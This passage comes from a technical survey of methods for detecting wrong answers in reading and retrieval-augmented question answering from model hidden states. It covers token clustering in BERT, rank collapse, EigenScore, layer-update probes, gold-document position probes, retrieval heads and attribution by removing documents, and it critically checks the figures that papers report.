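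The method is "unsupervised" only in the sense that it needs no labels for new answers. The network learned from 700 SQuAD answers and 475 SubjQA answers already marked right or wrong. A different reader model or a new type of document would probably require a new set of marked answers.

Like van Aken and colleagues, Muttenthaler and colleagues did not compare their method with the reader's output confidence. They argue that confidence scores depend heavily on the dataset and are unlikely to generalise. Their own measure has the same weakness, with raw scores of 49 on one dataset and 69 on the other.

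### The 91.37% accuracy

The abstract reports that the method predicts correctness with 91.37% accuracy on SQuAD and 80.7% on SubjQA. Muttenthaler and colleagues do not say which configuration produced either figure, and their results table contains only macro F1. The first row of the table lists a macro F1 of 45.65 for constant guessing on SQuAD, which means that about 84% of the test answers (708 of 843) belong to one class. Always guessing that class would therefore be about 84% accurate on SQuAD. By the same calculation, constant guessing would be about 73% accurate on SubjQA.

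With a 708 to 135 class split, the headline accuracy of 91.37% fits none of the usable SQuAD rows. A macro F1 of 88.43 requires an accuracy of at least 92.7%, and the heuristics alone would need nearly 92%. Similarity without heuristics has a macro F1 of 63.63 or less, so its accuracy could not exceed about 87%. The 91.37% probably comes from a different run or a different way of counting, and either way it is not evidence that similarity alone detects errors on SQuAD. The SubjQA figure is compatible with several rows, including the best combination.

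### Comparing whole answers in generative models

Goloviznina and Kotelnikov applied the idea to generative models in *I've got the "Answer"! Interpretation of LLMs Hidden States in Question Answering*, but they compared whole answers with each other instead of the tokens within one answer. They took 200 questions from MuSeRC, a Russian reading dataset, each with five right and five wrong answers. Each prompt contained the source text, the question and one of the answers, and they used the hidden state of the last token to represent the whole answer.

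In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the average similarity was 0.824 among right answers, 0.779 among wrong answers and 0.734 between the two groups. The order was the same in Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. The models wrote none of these answers, so the study shows how they represent supplied statements, not what happens when they make a mistake.

Paraphrasing could explain much of the grouping. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo reword existing answers to reach five per group. In one example, four of the five wrong answers are versions of the same sentence, that the servants reported a woman's death half an hour ago. Such sentences would have similar hidden states whether they were right or wrong. Each answer's similarity to "all" answers in its group may also include its similarity to itself, which is always 1. If so, excluding it would lower the wrong answers' similarity to each other to 0.724, just below their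 similarity to right answers.

Goloviznina and Kotelnikov called layers 9 to 16 weak partly because the gap between the groups tends to peak at layers 12 to 16. But a wide gap helps a detector, so these could equally be the best layers to examine. The peak also varies a lot from question to question. In LLaMA-2, layer 15 is the most common peak for right answers, but it accounts for only 38 of the 200.

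*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar design. It appends either the correct answer or a distractor to a multiple-choice question and compares the final hidden states layer by layer. The paper cautions that this comparison measures relative similarity and does not show that the difference causes the model to answer correctly.

Answers that a model has written itself provide a better test. *Right Makes Might* (2026) had Qwen3-4B attempt each of 1,000 maths problems ten times, without documents, and compared the model's representations of the attempts at the last of its 36 layers. Just before the model began its final answer, pairs of correct attempts were more similar than pairs that included a wrong one. Within the answer, the similarities rose to nearly 1, mainly because correct attempts contain the same answer.

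Even the earlier difference may reflect agreement more than correctness, since correct attempts are about to give the same answer, while wrong ones can give different answers. Agreement between samples is already a form of output confidence. In closed-book tests, Rana found that hidden states cluster around the average for the answer given, whether that answer is right or wrong.

### Spread within a generated answer

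More recent detectors again compare tokens within a single answer, but they differ in which pattern they treat as a sign of error. *D²HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) averages the distance of each answer token from the centre of the answer, over all layers. It reports that the tokens of wrong answers are more tightly clustered, the reverse of the 2020 result. On Belebele, a reading test with supplied passages, this measure alone reached an AUROC of 0.58 for Qwen1.5-7B, 0.64 for Llama-2-7B and 0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B. It reached 0.96 for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but output entropy scored 0.93 for the same model.

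*D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) again finds the opposite. It counts the directions in which a text's hidden states vary nearly as much as they do in the main direction, and treats a high count as a warning. On summaries of supplied documents, the AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.62 for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, even with the best layer chosen for each. The paper acknowledges that long or varied texts can also raise the count.

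The two measures are not direct opposites, because distances grow with the length of the vectors, while Raimondi and colleagues' count depends only on relative strengths. That difference can matter a great deal. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) tracked how hidden states move between tokens and layers, and on reasoning models its cosine scores were generally much weaker than its distance scores. The kind of answer probably matters too. A three-word answer should form one unit, but an explanation of several sentences should cover different things, and one whose tokens are very similar may just be repetitive.

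*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that hidden states tend to spread more widely when a model predicts the text well. Some of what these detectors measure may therefore already be available from the output probabilities.

For retrieval-augmented answering, similarity between the answer and its source may be more relevant than similarity within the answer. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) selects key tokens from the input and the answer, measures the statistical dependence between their hidden states, and treats weak dependence as a warning sign. Across four question-answering datasets, two of them with passages, its AUROC was on average about 29% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best other method that needs only one answer. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in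 LLMs with RAG* (2025) also reports that the hidden states of unsupported answers lie further from those of the prompt. Both methods suit a reader that ignores its documents. They seem less likely to catch one that copies "Gerhardt" from a distracting passage, because that answer is closely tied to the prompt.

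## What stuck or collapsed representations look like

When BERT had low confidence in an answer, van Aken and colleagues' plots showed most of its tokens staying in one cluster from layer to layer. Someone has to judge by eye whether the tokens in such plots have separated, so a detector needs a number that differs between right and wrong answers. Several measures of clustering exist, but tokens also become alike for reasons unrelated to error.

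### Measuring a cluster

The simplest measure of collapse is the mean pairwise cosine similarity between all the tokens of the input, including the question, the evidence and the answer. Muttenthaler and colleagues computed this score over the answer's tokens alone, and a high value suggested that the answer was correct. Over the whole input, a high value instead suggests that the answer is wrong, because the vectors for all three parts point in similar directions.

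For example, four tokens could have hidden states that are arrows of length 1 in a plane. If the arrows point at 0, 5, 10 and 15 degrees, their six pairwise similarities average 0.99, as they would for stuck representations. If they point at 0, 5, 90 and 95 degrees, they form two tight pairs at right angles to each other, and the average drops to 0.33.

Effective rank estimates how many directions the tokens' hidden states extend along. If the hidden states are the rows of a matrix, its singular values s₁, s₂, … measure how strongly the rows extend along each of the matrix's main directions. Dividing each singular value by their total gives shares p₁, p₂, …, and the effective rank is exp(−Σ p log p). It is 1 when all the hidden states lie along one line and k when they extend equally along k directions. The effective rank is 1.35 for the four stuck arrows and exactly 2 for the separated ones.

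*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure called prompt entropy, which squares the singular values before computing the shares and so gives more weight to the strongest direction. When prompt entropy is converted to a number of directions in the same way, the stuck arrows score 1.06 instead of 1.35, so values from the two measures aren't interchangeable.

A third measure is how much a representation changes from one layer to the next. *Alleviating Over-smoothing for Unsupervised Sentence Representation* (2023) computes the cosine similarity between a sentence's representations in adjacent layers, and one minus that similarity gives the amount of change. Representations can change a lot and still stay close together. If all four stuck arrows turned by 60 degrees in one layer, each would have a similarity of only 0.5 to its previous direction, while their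 similarity to each other would remain 0.99. BERT's low-confidence errors were like this, since every layer still moved the tokens, so a detector that looked only for a lack of movement would probably miss them.

Results also depend on whether researchers subtract the average hidden state first, as PCA does. After that step, the stuck and the separated arrows both have a mean pairwise similarity of about −0.33, so the measure no longer distinguishes them. PCA plots can also hide the difference, because a very tight cluster can fill the whole picture if the axes are scaled to fit the points.

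### Why tokens become alike

Attention on its own makes tokens more similar, because it replaces each token's information with a weighted average over several tokens. Suppose two tokens have the values 0 and 10, and each new value is 0.7 times the token's own value plus 0.3 times the other's. After one round the values are 3 and 7, and after a second they are 4.2 and 5.8. In a real model the weights also depend on the tokens, so as the tokens become more alike, their weights do too, and the averages converge even faster.

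Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved how fast this happens. They define the residual of a layer as what remains of its hidden states after subtracting the single vector that best fits all the tokens. For a network of L attention layers with one attention head each and nothing else, they show that

‖residual after L layers‖ ≤ (4β/√d)^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖residual of the input‖^(3^L)

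where β limits the size of the network's weights and d is the length of the vectors that attention compares. If 4β/√d equals 1 and the input's residual is 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than one hundred-millionth after three. All tokens then have practically the same hidden state. This is rank collapse, since the table of hidden states has shrunk to a single direction.

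Real transformers avoid this mainly through skip connections, which add each layer's result to the existing vector. A token's original information can therefore bypass any number of attention layers. Feed-forward blocks can also slow the collapse. Dong and colleagues tested BERT and two related models, ALBERT and XLNet, on 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. Without skip connections, the tokens quickly became identical in all three. Rank collapse therefore explains why attention makes tokens more alike, but a working reader doesn't collapse completely.

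A milder form occurs in working models. Shi, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Over-smoothing in BERT from the Perspective of Graph*, measured the mean pairwise similarity between tokens in 12-layer versions of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa (another BERT variant), all fine-tuned on SQuAD. The tokens started out different but became very similar by the last layer, where the average exceeded 0.9 in ALBERT and RoBERTa. Researchers call this over-smoothing. The inputs were again biographies, with no questions for the models to get wrong, so a high average in a late layer can't in itself be a sign of error.

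Shi and colleagues also compared token similarity with error rates in an ALBERT model that judged whether two sentences were paraphrases. For each layer, they measured how often a classifier using that layer's output was wrong. Layer 10 of 12 had both the lowest similarity and the lowest error rate, and both rose in layers 11 and 12. This suggests that over-smoothing makes a layer less useful. But a detector needs the inputs with the most similar tokens to be the ones the model gets wrong, and this result doesn't show that.

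Dong and colleagues conclude that layer normalisation, a step that rescales each token's vector, plays no role in rank collapse, while Shi and colleagues find that it can drive over-smoothing. They differ partly because rank and similarity are different properties. Arrows at 0, 5, 10 and 15 degrees have a rank of 2, because they don't lie on one line, but they point in almost the same direction. By Shi and colleagues' simplified criterion, normalisation pushes tokens together for only some of the SQuAD inputs. The analysis compares datasets rather than right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether BERT fails more often on those inputs.

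A classifier can still tell tokens apart when their representations are very similar, if the small differences between them are consistent. *MOOSComp* (2025) examined a BERT-based model that shortens long prompts by choosing which tokens to keep. The average similarity between tokens to keep and tokens to drop rose through the layers and was close to 1 in the last layer, even though the model has to distinguish them. The paper treats this similarity as a handicap.

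### Distinctions lost over long inputs

Generative readers have a related problem that affects the last token. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that two different inputs can lead to nearly the same final hidden state. Their theorem compares a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token. If the effect of position fades with distance, the two final states get closer as the sequence gets longer. Computers store these states with limited precision, so at some length the model can no longer respond differently to the two sequences.

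Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B's representations of two rows of ones that differed by a single digit became almost indistinguishable at a length of about 50. Random digits delayed the effect, and commas after every third digit kept the representations distinct. They also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in zero. Gemini began to answer "one" at a length of about 300, but did better when the zero came first. They attribute this difference to information from early tokens having more routes through the layers to the final token.

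Retrieved documents vary much more than rows of ones, so a collapse this complete is unlikely. In a long prompt, however, a small but important detail could still have little effect on the final state. The token measures above would not reveal this, because the tokens within each input could still be well separated. Detecting the loss requires comparing two inputs.

### Normal compression and the first token

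Generative models also normally compress their tokens in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues found a pronounced drop in prompt entropy there, but only mild changes in BERT. The middle layers still gave better results than the last layer on nearly all of 32 tasks that use a model's representations, such as classifying and grouping texts. The average advantage was between 2% and 16%. Some compression therefore appears useful, perhaps because it removes irrelevant details.

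*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same dip in entropy but places the best representations in later layers, because texts separated cleanly by meaning only after entropy had begun to rise again. Either way, low entropy is normal halfway through a generative model, so stuck representations are harder to recognise than in BERT. A fair test would have to compare right and wrong answers at the same layer.

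When BERT answers correctly, its last layers separate the answer from the other tokens, but those tokens often form one or more uniform clusters. In a 200-token input with a one-token answer, only 1% of token pairs include the answer, so the mean similarity could be high even though the model has singled out the right word.

A single unusual token can also distort the measures, as van Aken and colleagues found with the first token in their PCA plots of GPT-2. Suppose the four separated arrows are joined by a fifth token whose hidden state is 100 times as long and at right angles to them. The effective rank falls from 2 to 1.16, lower than that of the stuck arrows. If researchers also subtract the average, the similarities among the original four all rise above 0.99, so well-separated tokens look stuck. Without the subtraction, mean pairwise similarity is much less sensitive, because it ignores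 length and the first token of a long input appears in few of the pairs. Prompt entropy depends on length, so a first token with a very long hidden state could account for some of the dip in the middle layers.

### Spread across sampled answers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, built a detector from the shape of hidden states, but it compares whole answers instead of the tokens in one input. Their EigenScore works as follows:

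1. The model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness.
2. The researchers take the hidden state of each answer's last token in the middle layer, which is layer 17 of 32 in LLaMA-7B.
3. They compute a 10 × 10 covariance matrix Σ, which records how the ten states vary together.
4. The score is (1/K) log det(Σ + αI), where K is the number of answers, I is the identity matrix and α = 0.001 keeps the logarithm finite. This equals the average logarithm of the eigenvalues, which measure how far the answers spread in each direction.

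With two answers, each with a variance of 1, identical states give eigenvalues of 2 and 0 and a score of about −3.1. Unrelated states give eigenvalues of 1 and 1 and a score of about 0. A high score suggests that the model's answers differ in meaning. Spread is the sign of error here, whereas in the BERT pictures the sign was a lack of spread. The two findings are compatible, because a model that hasn't separated the evidence from the rest of the text may well give a different answer each time.

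The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-7B. CoQA (a set of conversations about a text) and SQuAD supply a passage, while the other two datasets are closed-book.

| Score | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the tokens | 0.641 | 0.575 | 0.740 | 0.836 |
| Entropy over several samples | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.728 | 0.834 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
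| EigenScore | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.765 | 0.827 |

EigenScore beats the best output score in the table by 0.056 and 0.066 on the datasets with passages and by 0.025 on Natural Questions, but it does slightly worse on TriviaQA. Chen and colleagues attribute the TriviaQA result to short answers, most of which are one or two words long. Answer length would also explain part of the advantage on the datasets with passages, where answers are longer and a model can phrase the same answer in more ways.

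Like other scores based on agreement, EigenScore can't easily detect errors when the reader gives the same wrong answer every time. Chen and colleagues try to reduce such overconfidence by clipping the most extreme values in the second-to-last layer as the model generates its answer. This raised EigenScore's AUROC on CoQA from 0.793 to 0.804, so most of its performance comes from measuring disagreement. They also found that layers near the middle worked clearly better than the earliest and last ones.

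### What each layer adds

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, used movement between layers and needed only one answer. Their score estimates whether a layer's change to a token comes mainly from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, or from the feed-forward block, which they regard as a source of parametric knowledge. For each token and layer, they proceed as follows:

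1. They average the attention weights over all heads to see which tokens the model attends to.
2. They subtract the token's old hidden state from its new one, which gives the update.
3. They measure how far the update points towards each token's hidden state, and convert these lengths into shares that sum to one.
4. They compare the shares with the attention weights for the 20 tokens that receive the most attention. The measure they use, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

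If a layer attends to three tokens with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the update points towards them in the same proportions, the score is 0. If the update's proportions are instead 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the score is 0.37. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention drove the update and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward block did.

Averaging the scores over the answer's tokens gives one number per layer. A small neural network with fewer than 16,000 parameters learns to recognise wrong answers from these numbers. The table compares its AUROC with those of SAPLMA, an earlier probe trained directly on hidden states, and semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

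| Model and dataset | ICR Probe | SAPLMA | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, SQuAD | 0.814 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HotpotQA | 0.841 | 0.819 | 0.747 |
| Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SQuAD | 0.746 | 0.693 | 0.690 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.792 | 0.775 | 0.735 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.768 | 0.823 | 0.758 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.763 | 0.711 | 0.733 |
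| Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.798 | 0.770 | 0.734 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.721 |

The ICR Probe beats semantic entropy in every row, although its lead on TriviaQA is only about 0.01. It scores below SAPLMA on TriviaQA for two of the three models. TriviaQA is closed-book, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether their prompts for SQuAD and HotpotQA included the passages. Their printed examples show questions without any accompanying text, so the models may have answered without reading a passage.

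Much of the signal comes from the shape of the update. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention weights with equal ones, the score measured only how evenly the update was spread over the tokens, and the AUROC on SQuAD with Gemma-2 fell from 0.814 to 0.777. Leaving out the middle layers (15 to 28 of 42) reduced it to 0.758, a larger drop than leaving out the early or late layers. In tests of single layers on HaluEval, a set of questions for testing such detectors, the best layers were 11 of 28 in Qwen2.5, 21 of 42 in Gemma-2 and 10 of 32 in Llama-3, all in or near the middle third.

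The pattern doesn't always transfer to other questions. For Llama-3, a probe trained on SQuAD reached only 0.566 on TriviaQA, little better than chance.

### Wrong answers that resemble right ones

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, explain why some errors are much easier to detect than others. In closed-book experiments, they tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates, each written as a sentence to complete, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is".

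One study sorted wrong answers by how much the model had relied on the person's name, measured by blocking attention from the name's tokens and recording how far the output probabilities shifted. An error counted as "associated" if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" if it wasn't. For example, a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is probably drawing on a real link between him and the city, whereas a birthplace for someone it has no information about is a guess. Llama-3 gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

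Cheang and colleagues then compared the last token's hidden state across different questions. In the early layers of Llama-3, the average similarity within each group was about 0.9. By layer 25 of 32, it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. When the model knows something about a person, that information moves the hidden state in a direction specific to that person. Otherwise, the hidden state mostly reflects the wording that all such questions share.

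As a result, the unassociated errors form a separate cluster, while the associated errors overlap with correct answers. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher means better separated, separation from correct answers was 0.397 for unassociated errors and 0.002 for associated errors. Detectors were also better at telling unassociated errors from correct answers, as the table of their AUROC for Llama-3 shows.

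| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |

With a threshold of 0.5, detection caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught only 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. This weaker detection matters most for well-known subjects, where associated errors are more common. They made up 14% of all answers, or nearly a third of the errors, for the people with the most Wikipedia views, compared with 1% of answers for the least known.

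The design exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Associated errors are defined as those where the model used the name at least as much as in an average correct answer, so some resemblance to correct answers is built in. Cheang and colleagues point out that changing the hidden states directly, without blocking attention, also affected the two groups similarly. The questions also followed only four templates, and freer wording might loosen the cluster of unassociated errors.

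The two kinds of error correspond well to the two patterns in BERT. Associated errors resemble BERT's confident errors, since in both the hidden states look much like those of correct answers. Unassociated errors resemble its low-confidence errors, since in both the model's output probabilities are more spread out. But in BERT the tokens of a single input cluster together, while in Llama-3 the last tokens of many different questions do. A question could therefore belong to Cheang and colleagues' cluster even if its own tokens were well separated.

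Their results also help show whether hidden states add anything to output confidence, which the BERT study left open. For unassociated errors, the probe improves on answer probability by 0.07, so most of the signal was already in the output. For associated errors, it improves by 0.20, from chance level to a weak signal. Hidden states add most where answer probability is no better than chance, but still too little for a reliable detector.

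### Stuckness with retrieved documents

None of these studies tested whether stuck representations predict errors when a model answers from retrieved documents. Chen and colleagues' experiments on CoQA and SQuAD come closest, but they used fixed passages and a score that measured spread across samples.

Such a test would need a different design from the BERT pictures. If a generative reader receives the documents before the question, most of the hidden states don't depend on the question, so an average over all tokens would hardly change between a question the model can answer and one it can't. The average would probably depend more on the search results, since five passages about one company should have more similar hidden states than five about unrelated topics. Any sign that the model failed to match the question to its evidence would have to come from the question and answer tokens and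 their similarity to particular passages.

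## Finding the right document but giving the wrong answer

In a generative reader, the last token of the prompt comes after both the documents and the question, so its hidden states can combine the two. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained probes on these hidden states to predict the gold document's position in the prompt. The probes were often right even when the model's answer was wrong, which Lu and colleagues call "know but don't tell".

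### A probe for the document's position

Models tend to use information at the start or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. They might overlook a document in the middle, or they might find it and then fail to use it. To tell these two failures apart, Lu and colleagues wrote prompts with 30 documents followed by a question. One document contained the answer, and the other 29 were relevant to the question but did not answer it.

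A second task replaced the documents with 100 pairs of random strings. The prompt gave the first string of one pair (the key), and the model had to return the second (the value), which it could not have learned in training. The main models were Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which have 32 layers each. Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, served as a further check.

In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers put the gold document at 11 positions in turn (1, 3, 6 and so on up to 30) and saved the last token's hidden state after every layer. For each layer, a linear classifier then learned to predict the position. It gives every position j a score wⱼ·x + bⱼ, where x is the hidden state, and training minimises

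J = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(w_yᵢ·xᵢ + b_yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ) ]

where N is the number of prompts and yᵢ is the true position in prompt i. The fraction is the probability that the classifier gives to the true position. With three positions scored 2, 1 and 0, the first being correct, this probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. The probe never has to choose among all 30 documents or all 100 pairs, so guessing would be right 9% of the time.

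On the string pairs, the probe's accuracy rose through the early layers and was near perfect by layer 13 of 32. The probe identified the right pair even when the model returned the wrong value or reported that the key was missing. However, the task is easy to solve by matching, because the question contains the exact key used in the pair.

On the documents, the best layer's probe was right more often than the model's answers at every position. This gap is harder to interpret, because picking one of 11 positions is a different task from writing the correct answer. Lu and colleagues also report the two accuracies separately, not how often the probe was right on the questions the model got wrong. If the probe were right on 80% of prompts and the model on 60%, the probe would have found the gold document in at least half of the model's errors, but it could have missed it in the other half.

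The probe was most accurate when the gold document was at the start or end of the prompt, with near-perfect accuracy from early layers onwards. When the document was in the middle, accuracy took more layers to rise and fell again after its peak. PCA plots for Llama-3 show a similar pattern. The researchers moved the gold document through the 11 positions in one set of documents and plotted the last token's hidden state for each. The 11 points were tangled in the early layers, formed a path in order of position in the middle layers, and lost that order in the late ones.

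They also converted the hidden states at each layer into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. Up to layer 20 of 32, the correct answer's score was low and nearly the same wherever the gold document was placed. So in Llama-3 the gold document's position can be read from the hidden states before the answer starts to form, which would leave time for a warning. Placing the gold document last produced the sharpest rise in the score at layer 20, but the lowest score after the final layer.

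A probe that always finds the gold document can't detect errors by itself, though. If it succeeds equally often on right and wrong answers, as it nearly does with the string pairs, using its success to predict correct answers gives an AUROC of about 0.5. A detector would need some aspect of the search that differs between right and wrong answers.

### Later location and lower accuracy

Lu and colleagues found one candidate, the layer where the probe is most accurate. They ran further prompts with 35, 40, 45 and 50 documents. For each position of the gold document, they recorded the layer where probe accuracy peaked and how often the model answered correctly. They kept only positions where the probe was more than 60% accurate. Positions with a later peak layer had lower answer accuracy (p < 0.00005 under the null hypothesis of zero slope).

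Each data point is a document position, averaged over many questions, so the result does not show that a single error can be caught this way. A single question has no peak layer, because the peak is the layer where a probe does best across many prompts. Placing a document in the middle might also delay the search and lower accuracy without the delay causing any errors. Neighbouring positions probably behave alike, so the points are not independent, and the p-value may make the result look more certain than it is.

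A detector based on the gold document's position could be weak. Suppose the gold document is equally often at an early-peaking position, where the model answers 70% of questions correctly, and a late-peaking one, where it answers 50% correctly. A detector that flagged every question with the gold document at the late-peaking position would have an AUROC of only 0.60.

A direct test would be to record, for each question, the layer after which the probe's prediction stops changing, and check whether that layer is later when the answer is wrong. Lu and colleagues did not run this test.

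The position effect varies between models. *LongCrafter* (2026) placed the gold document at five positions among 20 documents and compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B trained on different data. Models trained on one dataset found the document with near-perfect accuracy at every position. With other datasets, accuracy fell as the document was placed later, to about 71% for one Llama version and 40% for one Qwen version. A link between position, layer and accuracy in one model may therefore be much weaker in another.

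*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) still found a position effect on MuSiQue, whose questions require several documents. Adding distracting documents to the gold ones lowered Ministral-8B's accuracy by 7.69% when the gold documents were near the beginning and by 11.04% when they were in the middle. All the models scored close to zero without documents, so knowledge from training can't explain these results.

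### Which document did the model use?

Because the probe is trained on the gold document's position, it estimates which document contains the correct answer, which may not be the document the model takes its answer from. If one document names Steve Burton as the actor in *General Hospital* and another names Jason Gerhardt, the probe could point to the first while the model copies "Gerhardt" from the second. BERT's supporting-fact probe has the same limitation.

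Such a mismatch could be a sign that the answer is wrong. A detector could check whether the model's answer appears in the document that the probe picks, but this would miss a wrong answer taken from the right document.

Models often give a wrong answer even after finding the right document. In *VELD-QA*, when the search had found every gold page, 87% of the Gemini 2.5 models' errors were cases where the model cited the correct page but gave the wrong value. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) tested a method in which models choose paragraphs to read. Of the 2,758 answers that did not match the reference, 1,510 came after the model had read every necessary paragraph, though some of these may have been correct answers in different words.

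A citation is not reliable evidence that the model used the document, either. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions with a relevant and an irrelevant document, then copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which ones changed the decision to cite. That decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. Strengthening the components involved by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers, so citing seems partly separate from answering. Conversely, in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), models often gave correct answers that needed two facts but cited only one.

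### Attention to the evidence

Attention weights show more directly where a model takes information from. *SelfElicit* (Liu, Amjad and colleagues, 2025) averaged the attention each context sentence received as the model produced the first token of its answer, then tested how well this average separated supporting facts from other sentences on HotpotQA. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B.

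| Layers (of 32) | AUROC for finding supporting facts |
|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.59 |
| 9–16 | 0.75 |
| 17–24 | 0.92 |
| 25–32 | 0.91 |

Layers in the second half of the model distinguished the evidence from other text well, while those in the first quarter hardly did. The deeper layers attended much more to the evidence than to other text whether the answer was right or wrong, so strong attention to the evidence isn't enough to show that an answer is correct.

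Liu and colleagues also showed that some errors were avoidable. They put markers around the sentences that received the most attention and asked the model again. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 58.9% to 68.5%, compared with 60.7% when they marked the entire context. In one example, the model had named FC Porto as the team Lars Lunde played for in the 1987 European Cup final. With the markers, it correctly named Bayern Munich, which lost that final to Porto. Because making the information more prominent changed the answers, this is better evidence than the probe's accuracy that the model had located the information but was not using it well.

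A classifier can also distinguish helpful from unhelpful documents as a whole. *Towards Knowledge Checking in Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2024) trained one on Mistral-7B's internal representations, using 100 documents of each kind. The classifier told them apart on questions the model could answer from memory, where checks based on the model's answers or probabilities did poorly.

### Heads that copy from the prompt

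Averaging over all attention heads hides large differences between them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long unrelated text, asked the model about it, and looked for heads that copy. A head copies a token when the input token it attends to most is in the hidden sentence and is the same as the token the model is writing. Its retrieval score is

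|tokens the head copies ∩ tokens of the hidden sentence| / |tokens of the hidden sentence|

so a head that copies 9 of 10 tokens scores 0.9. Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. One hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. When the researchers switched off these retrieval heads, the model recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead. Switching off random other heads had little effect.

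Retrieval heads also matter for ordinary documents. Switching them off in Mistral-7B lowered its F1 score on questions about recent news articles by as much as 23.1%.

Wu and colleagues also observed that retrieval heads behaved differently for different errors. When a model made up an answer, the heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which carries little information. When it extracted the wrong text, the heads were active but focused on the wrong section. A detector might recognise the first pattern without knowing the answer, but the second looks like normal copying, much as BERT's confident errors looked like correct answers. The second pattern still shows which section the model copied from, so a detector could compare that section with the one a position probe picks.

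Watching a fixed list of retrieval heads would miss much of the copying. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that Llama-3.1-8B had about 13 active retrieval heads per token on average, but 238 of its 1,024 heads were active at some point. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero as they switched off more of the heads active at each token, up to 20. They also trained a probe on the last layer's hidden state to predict which heads were copying, and it reached an F1 of 0.83. Hidden states therefore contain detailed information about copying, but this experiment did not test whether the model copied the right text.

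### Removing or changing a document

Changing the documents and observing the answer gives causal evidence of what the model used. The simplest test removes one document at a time. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the score for document i as

sᵢ = log p(Y | C, X) − log p(Y | C without cᵢ, X)

where Y is the answer, C the full set of documents, cᵢ the document removed and X the question. If the answer's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.06 without the document, the score is 2.3. If a second document contains the same fact and the probability falls only to 0.55, the score is 0.09, even if the model did use the first one.

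*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) refines this by comparing the model's full output distributions, instead of the probability of one answer, to find the sentences an answer depends on. It also traces this dependence to particular attention heads and feed-forward blocks.

A removal test also needs a control, since removing any text might change an answer. *DocTrace* (2026) masked the parts of visual documents that a model had cited, then masked the same number of uncited parts. Masking the cited parts changed the answer in 82.8% of cases, compared with 9.6% for the uncited parts. The test used only answers that were originally correct, and cited evidence might matter less when the model is wrong.

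In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed facts instead of deleting them. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and had relied on memory if it repeated the original. For example, after they changed the iPhone's release year to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered "June 29, 1967".

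Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable claims came from memory. These rates depend on how plausible the false value is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the false dates were off by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they were off by 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date may still have used the passage for other parts of its answer.

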